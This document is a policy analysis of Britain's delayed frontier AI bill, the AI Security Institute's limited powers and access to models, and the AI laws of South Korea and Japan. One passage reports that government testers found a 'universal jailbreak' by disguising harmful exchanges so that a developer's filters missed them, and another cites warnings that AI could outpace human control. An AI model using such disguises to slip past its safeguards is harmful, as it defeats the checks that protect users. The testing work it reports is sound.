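By then, people calling for an "AI bill" had at least three different laws in mind. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated bill and a new regulator, mainly to protect people from discrimination, invasions of privacy and harm without a remedy. The committee, which has members from both Houses, also wanted due diligence duties for developers, not just for the businesses that use their products (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). The government missed its mid-November deadline to reply.

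The committee's Labour chair, Alex Sobel, was separately proposing a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain. Bills from individual MPs seldom pass without the government's support.

The third proposal, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is closest to the manifesto promise. Published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, it lists ten gaps in British law on frontier AI and recommends how to fill them. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, including the chair, Liam Byrne, so the pressure for a law was coming from the government's own side. Burnham has also praised Sunak for founding AISI, which makes it hard to blame the delay on a fight between the parties.

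### What AISI can do

AISI is a research organisation inside the government. It tests models before and after release, studies how to make them safer, and advises ministers. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart, CAISI. The government has since announced another £500 million, but that sum also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI's share is unclear.

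The institute hired technical staff quickly. By May 2024, it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. In April, it tested publicly available models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards, and their ability to act autonomously. It also released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use.

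The institute's later research covers much more than weapons. In 2026 it published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in text and speech across five languages. The institute also examined whether AI systems would become harder to oversee as they grow more capable.

Some of this testing has changed what developers do. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The testers had disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic said it had redesigned its safeguards to stop that whole class of attack. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Computer Weekly that AISI works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use a system.

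Anthropic had good reason to make that fix, since a jailbreak embarrasses the company and a better filter costs it little. The example is therefore weaker evidence of how a company would respond if AISI advised it to delay a profitable model for six months.

### Models it did not get

In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but noted that AISI already received recent frontier models from companies including Google DeepMind before their release (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

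Two months later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only American organisations could use the model at first, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. AISI had tested the Astra model from OpenAI, another American company, the same week. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

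Those fears soon looked reasonable. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) quotes a senior US official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". Neither company confirmed the request to Kelly.

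The Trump administration reversed the decision within weeks, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the White House, but British ministers had learned that a single request from a foreign government could cut off their best source of information about AI risk.

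How much an institute loses this way depends on who can use the model. AISI can test a publicly sold model as soon as it is released, though by then users are already exposed to any flaw it finds. It can't do this with a model that only selected American organisations may use.

### What it cannot compel

The Commons committee's main point about AISI is that it "is not a regulator". AISI has no legal power to respond if a company refuses to hand over a model, fails to report an accident, or releases a model that AISI considers dangerous. Ritchie adds in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but can't make it do so.

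The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for such powers. In October, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hoped instead to work with companies on good practice, which could later become formal technical standards. The paper also warned that risks were emerging earlier, during a model's development. AISI depends most on a company's goodwill at that stage, because nothing is yet on sale.

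There is a serious argument for keeping AISI as it is. Companies may share more with a research partner than with an agency that can fine them, and good researchers may prefer testing models to writing enforcement notices. The Commons committee agrees that the government must protect AISI's voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent. But this argument mainly concerns which body should hold enforcement powers. Ministers could create a separate regulator, as the human rights committee wants, and let AISI advise it. ControlAI would prefer to make AISI the regulator.

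A British law would also have had limited effect on the September refusals. If it had required companies to give AISI a model before selling it in Britain, a developer could have obeyed both the law and the White House by delaying the British release. The law might not have covered Mythos 5.1 at all, because Anthropic was not yet offering it to British customers.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

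On 29 November AISI's leaders sent Burnham a letter, and the next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages he read. In them, AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It believed that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it called this highly uncertain.

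AISI also wrote in the letter that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. It cited OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth roughly twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

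He responded by proposing a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on four principles. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to reach agreement there. Most of the principles correspond to gaps that the Commons committee had found in British law 12 days earlier.

| Burnham's principle | Gaps in British law |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Controls on training and internal use; a power to stop a model |
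| Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly | Compulsory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | A power to obtain models; independent checks on safety claims |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Safeguards for releases that no one can reverse, such as open weights |

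Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Byrne asked whether companies would accept his principles. She pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories, including some at Anthropic, were worried and had told him governments needed to intervene.

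He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

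Burnham told MPs that his four principles should start a conversation about global guardrails in which "we are all talking the same language". The best argument for seeking international agreement first is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and the Commons committee accepts that these companies are outside Britain's legal reach. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop a laboratory in California from losing control of one.

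The drawback is that Burnham has exchanged a process with one veto player for one with many. The G20 has 21 members (19 countries, the EU and the African Union) and works by consensus. If each member independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to the compact, the chance of all 21 agreeing would be less than 1% (0.8²¹). Each would need about a 97% chance of agreeing for the odds to be roughly even. But governments bargain, so failure is less likely than a text weak enough for everyone to accept, including Trump, who had rejected global control of AI in September.

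Even a strong compact would not bind companies by itself, because G20 agreements are political promises and each country would still have to pass its own law. Britain could negotiate abroad while legislating at home, as the Commons committee recommends. The principles would probably be more persuasive if the country proposing them had already adopted them.

### Explanations for the delay

People in Westminster have discussed hopes of investment more openly than any other explanation for the bill's delay. The human rights committee found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI action plan, suggested that it might need a central body able to override existing regulations for AI products on trial. By September 2026 Clifford had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing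 a public research funder. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's new job shows how close the industry is to government, but it doesn't show that he or Anthropic delayed the bill.

Concern for growth is a better reason to avoid rules that burden thousands of British businesses than to avoid a law covering a handful of mostly foreign companies. The main risk of such a law is that those companies would invest less in Britain or release models there later. Yet most of them have signed the EU's code of practice, under a law that can fine them. The Commons committee thinks regulation would help growth, because people won't use AI they don't trust.

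Alignment with Washington fits the timing of the first postponement well, and may also explain why Britain had not signed the Finland-led declaration in September. Wingate reports that the declaration called for human control and mandatory steps before a model's release, and signing it would have made it harder for Burnham to present himself to Trump as an "honest broker". AISI's dependence on American companies gives ministers another reason for caution. But Burnham contradicted Trump at the United Nations, and American policy has shifted. On 9 October Trump's task force said developers must report security incidents, so a British reporting duty would no longer differ much from American policy.

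The copyright dispute delayed the AI bill because ministers chose to combine copyright with frontier safety. Musicians, authors and film-makers objected to AI companies training on their work without permission, and their supporters in the House of Lords repeatedly defeated the government over it in 2025. A bill covering both subjects was bound to take longer than one on frontier safety alone. Ministers could have dealt with frontier safety separately, as copyright is not among the Commons committee's ten gaps.

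Changes of leadership are a weaker explanation for the bill's delay. Burnham became prime minister in 2026, and a new government needs time to settle its priorities. But Labour had already been in power for about two years without introducing the bill, and Narayan was responsible for AI before and after Burnham took office.

The concern that any early law would soon be out of date applies to some rules more than others. AISI's letter supports it up to a point, because Parliament can't sensibly require a particular method of keeping AI under control if nobody knows one that works. A compute threshold could also become outdated. But a duty to report serious incidents or a power to obtain a model for testing would not depend on any particular technique. Parliament could also let ministers update the details by regulation, as it did for illegal AI-generated content in the Crime and Policing Act.

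Ministers also struggled to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Tsebelis would count this government as a single veto player, but even a prime minister with a large majority has to choose between laws on discrimination, frontier testing and superintelligence, each of which has its own supporters in the party.

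AISI's success may have made a law seem less urgent. Ritchie reports that some people oppose regulating models directly because they think AISI already provides the protection, and Narayan pointed to its access to new models when MPs asked him about legislation. A capable state institute can substitute for a binding rule as long as companies cooperate. The refusals in September showed how quickly cooperation can end, but Burnham has so far responded by asking companies to work with AISI, without requiring them to.

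## South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

South Korea and Japan both set up AI safety institutes in 2024, as Britain had done a year earlier. Unlike Britain, they then passed national AI laws, about five months apart. South Korea's AI Basic Act puts duties on companies and lets the science ministry fine them. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, companies are asked to cooperate but face no fines if they don't.

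The two governments' official views on AI risk do not explain the difference between their laws. Japan began the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI in 2023, and South Korea co-hosted a summit in Seoul in May 2024 at which AI companies made voluntary safety commitments.

### A shared bill during a constitutional crisis

South Korean legislators had introduced 19 AI bills, which a National Assembly committee merged into one in November 2024. On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly voted to lift it within hours and impeached him on 14 December. The Assembly passed the AI act by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December, the day before it impeached the acting president.

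The opposition Democratic Party controlled the Assembly and the conservatives held the presidency, so a contested bill could easily have failed. A week before the AI vote, the acting president had vetoed six bills that the opposition supported. He would have had little reason to veto the AI act, since the governing conservatives also voted for it, and it passed with far more than the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

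The crisis probably didn't help the act, because the committee had agreed on the text before the crisis began. But the act's passage during the crisis does show how little the parties disagreed about AI. The act also survived a change of ruling party in June 2025, when Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidency. His government wrote the decree that fills in the details.

### Duties and fines

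Most of the duties below appear in Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's summary.

| Type of AI | What the company must do | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI, such as software for hiring or loan decisions | Tell users in advance; manage risks; plan how to explain results; have people supervise the system; keep records for five years | Fine for not telling users; corrective order for the rest |
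| Generative AI | Tell users in advance; label the output, so that people can clearly recognise a deepfake | Fine for not telling users; corrective order for missing labels |
| Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; set up a risk management system; send the results to the ministry | Corrective order |

Companies must work out whether their AI is high-impact, though they can ask the ministry to decide. The listed areas include student assessment and decisions about public services, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. The government can add more areas by decree. It also set the compute threshold by decree, so it could lower the threshold without an Assembly vote.

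The strictest duties apply only to a model that exceeds the compute threshold, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have a wide and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold could therefore argue that it is exempt because it does not meet one of the other conditions.

Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that South Korean officials called these duties a world first. South Korea was the first country to impose such duties, but the EU's duties for the largest models had applied since August 2025, and California's law had taken effect three weeks before South Korea's.

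The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for it: failing to tell users in advance, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A foreign company without a Korean office needs a representative if its annual revenue is at least 1 trillion won, among other tests. For a company of exactly that size, the maximum fine is

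30 million / 1 trillion = 0.003% of revenue,

a thousandth of the EU's 3%. An order to change a product could cost far more than the fine for ignoring it.

### The grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. The grace period also covers investigations and corrective orders, with rare exceptions. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists these as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation.

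Companies had asked the ministry to suspend the duties themselves, but it refused, according to Yoo (2025) in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The refusal may make little difference in the first year. In IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critic quotes ministry documents that describe the goal as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

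The act is still a binding rule because it has a legal basis, named parties and a penalty. But the same ministry decides when to start imposing the penalty, and a delay of "at least" a year lets it wait longer. The ministry could therefore suspend, by itself, most of the force of duties that took a majority in the Assembly to create. Developers may neglect those duties in the meantime, as many in the EU neglected their training-data summaries until the Commission could punish them.

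In October, South Korea was still using the first year of its AI Basic Act for guidance rather than punishment, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). The article reports that Amazon Web Services, which the act can regulate, considered this approach a useful example for other countries. Its approval suggests that the act had not yet burdened the company much.

### Amendments from both parties

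The Assembly first amended the act on 30 December 2025, before it took effect. According to Shin & Kim, the amendment mainly helps the industry and people who struggle to use AI. For example, since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy. That day, the business newspaper Edaily reported that companies were still uneasy about how to tell whether their AI was high-impact.

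*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine more amendments that legislators then proposed between 22 June and 3 August, none of which had passed by 7 August. A conservative wants the state to designate and manage models that threaten national security, and a Democrat wants companies to set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Another Democrat would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. A second conservative would split that duty between developers, who would add machine-readable marks, and service providers, who would add visible ones. Both main parties are thus proposing to tighten some rules and relax or clarify others, which is very different from the divide in the US Congress.

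### The fight over incident reports

The ministry has also drafted a binding notice on how developers of the largest models must comply. They would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it. Within seven days of that report, they would have to describe their initial response. Within 15 days of the same report, they would have to explain the cause, the damage and how they will prevent a repeat.

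In August, the software lobby BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to postpone the notice (BSA, 2026). The ministry had set up a study group in March to consider changes to the act. BSA, which belongs to the group, argued that companies should not have to prepare for duties that might soon change. The complaint about wasted work is reasonable, but postponing the notice would also leave the largest developers without detailed rules for as long as the group deliberates.

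BSA also objected to the draft's definition of an incident, which covers actual harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights. South Korea's constitution counts property and privacy among those rights. BSA fears that companies would have to report trivial errors, and wants to limit reports to harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. But a limit like that in California's law is part of the reason OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack, in which nobody died or was injured. South Korea's wider definition might cover a similar hack of a Korean company.

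Another objection concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a Korean company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10²⁴. The total is

9.5 × 10²⁵ + 0.6 × 10²⁵ = 1.01 × 10²⁶,

just above the threshold. If the model met the other two conditions, the Korean company would take on all the duties, including assessing risks from the original training that it knows little about. The original developer would have none. BSA would make the company responsible only for risks from its own changes, but then nobody would have to assess the rest. The problem should be rare, because that much fine-tuning would cost about $8 million at the prices assumed earlier.

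### Was industrial promotion the price?

The South Korean act gives more space to helping the AI industry than to regulating it. In the official table of contents from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), 17 articles deal with developing AI and supporting the companies that make it, including articles on training data, start-ups and data centres, while five contain the main duties for companies. In its summary on the day the act passed, the ministry listed support for industry before trust. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025), a study for a state research institute, concludes that the act combines a European concern for rights with an American focus on industry, and leans towards industry.

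Both parties seem to have wanted an AI industry and accepted light rules as part of building one. Combining subsidies and regulation in a single act gave almost every legislator something to vote for, but the vote shows little sign that one side wanted regulation and the other resisted it. The small fines and the grace period look more like concessions than the subsidies do, since they made the duties easier for companies to accept.

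Critics on the industry's side also object to combining the two aims. ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the act defines AI too broadly and relies on blunt triggers for regulation. ITIF wants the Assembly to narrow the definition to systems that create new problems.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the act was fully in force by September. The government wanted Japan to be the world's "most AI-friendly country", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a company's only obligation is to cooperate with government measures, which includes following guidelines and taking part in surveys.

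The government has four main tools:

1. **Ask.** It can request information from companies.
2. **Investigate.** It can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights or interests.
3. **Advise.** It can give a company guidance on what to change.
4. **Publish.** It can tell the public what it found.

Lawyers disagree about whether publishing includes naming a company. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* states that the government may name companies when necessary. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, describes naming only as a suggestion with no formal mechanism. During the Diet debate, the government said it could warn the public about harmful AI systems by name, which would in effect name the developer of a well-known product.

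The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that both chambers also passed a non-binding resolution urging stronger measures against deepfakes. Legislators were worried about this specific harm but left the response to the government.

Guidelines detail what companies should do, and officials can revise them without the Diet's approval. The government approved guidelines under the act on 19 December 2025 and a national AI plan four days later. The separate AI Guidelines for Business reached version 1.2 in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

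### Why obey without a fine?

Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, an official request that a company has no legal duty to follow. In the classic case from 1965, the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The request itself carried no penalty, but the ministry controlled imports of the coking coal Sumitomo needed, and the company gave in when the ministry threatened to restrict its supply.

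Japanese officials now have less freedom to pressure companies into following their guidance. Since 1994 the Administrative Procedure Act has prohibited them from treating a company badly because it declined to do so. They also have less leverage over AI developers, since a laboratory in California doesn't need an import quota or licence from Japan to release a model.

A company might still comply for other reasons. After an official warning, Japanese customers may avoid its product and public bodies may decline to buy it. Ignoring nonbinding requests also makes it easier for legislators to argue for fines. These pressures have less effect on an obscure developer of a deepfake app than on a company with a reputation to protect in Japan.

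A dispute in October 2025 shows how hard it is to measure the effect of Japan's act. The government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright with Sora 2, a video generator that people were using to copy anime characters. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control after complaints from several countries, so it might have made the same changes without the request.

Guidance can plausibly replace penalties when a company can fix a visible problem cheaply. It seems much less likely to work when a ministry wants a developer to delay a profitable model or admit to an accident that nobody else knows about. Britain's testing institute has the same weakness.

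### Why did the two countries choose differently?

Party conflict was low in both countries. Japan's governing coalition had lost its lower house majority in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes to pass its AI act, and it got them. Low conflict probably made both laws possible, but it can't explain why only one has fines. State capacity and centralisation don't explain the difference either, because both countries have experienced ministries and an AI safety institute, and neither government could pass a law without votes from its opponents.

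Different legal models are a better explanation for why the two laws differ. South Korean drafters borrowed from the EU's AI Act, while Japanese officials already had a familiar way to influence companies without penalties. A comparison of only two countries cannot rule out other causes, such as how hard each country's companies lobbied. The practical difference was small in 2026, when South Korea was also relying on guidance, but it could become much larger after January 2027 if the ministry starts to impose fines.

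### Comparing eight jurisdictions

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare such different systems, and covers South Korea, Japan, China, India, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The framework assesses all of a jurisdiction's official AI policies together, so that a single famous law does not decide the result. It has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and social and economic benefits. Evaluators divide each criterion into smaller questions and score each from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a detailed one), citing the text that supports the score.

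The paper has not yet used the framework to rank jurisdictions. It gives scores only to illustrate one question, about legal force, and bases them on each jurisdiction's main AI-specific document alone. South Korea and the EU would get 5 because their acts are binding laws, and Singapore would get 2 because its guidance is detailed but voluntary. The paper does not score Japan, but uses its act as an example of a law without any means of coercion.

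South Korea's 5 measures only the legal status of its act, so the grace period does not lower it. Legal force also counts for very little in the framework's overall score. Each category has a weight of 1/5, legal force belongs to one of six criteria in its category, and that criterion has at least four questions. The gap between South Korea's 5 and Singapore's 2 would therefore change the total by at most

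3 × 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 0.025 points

on a five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to start with the category results. They also warn that a review of documents can underrate informal practices that work well. This matters most for Japan, where a phone call from a ministry might achieve more than a published guideline, or nothing at all.

The eight jurisdictions were chosen to include different levels of technical capacity and different kinds of government. This makes the sample useful for testing whether the questions make sense in different systems, but not for estimating how common any system is. For example, two of the eight have a comprehensive AI statute at the centre of their policy, which does not mean that a quarter of the world's governments do. Even if South Korea and the EU turned out to have fewer accidents than the other six, that would not show that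 penalties make AI safer, because the eight also differ in wealth, in the size of their AI industries and in how readily companies report accidents.
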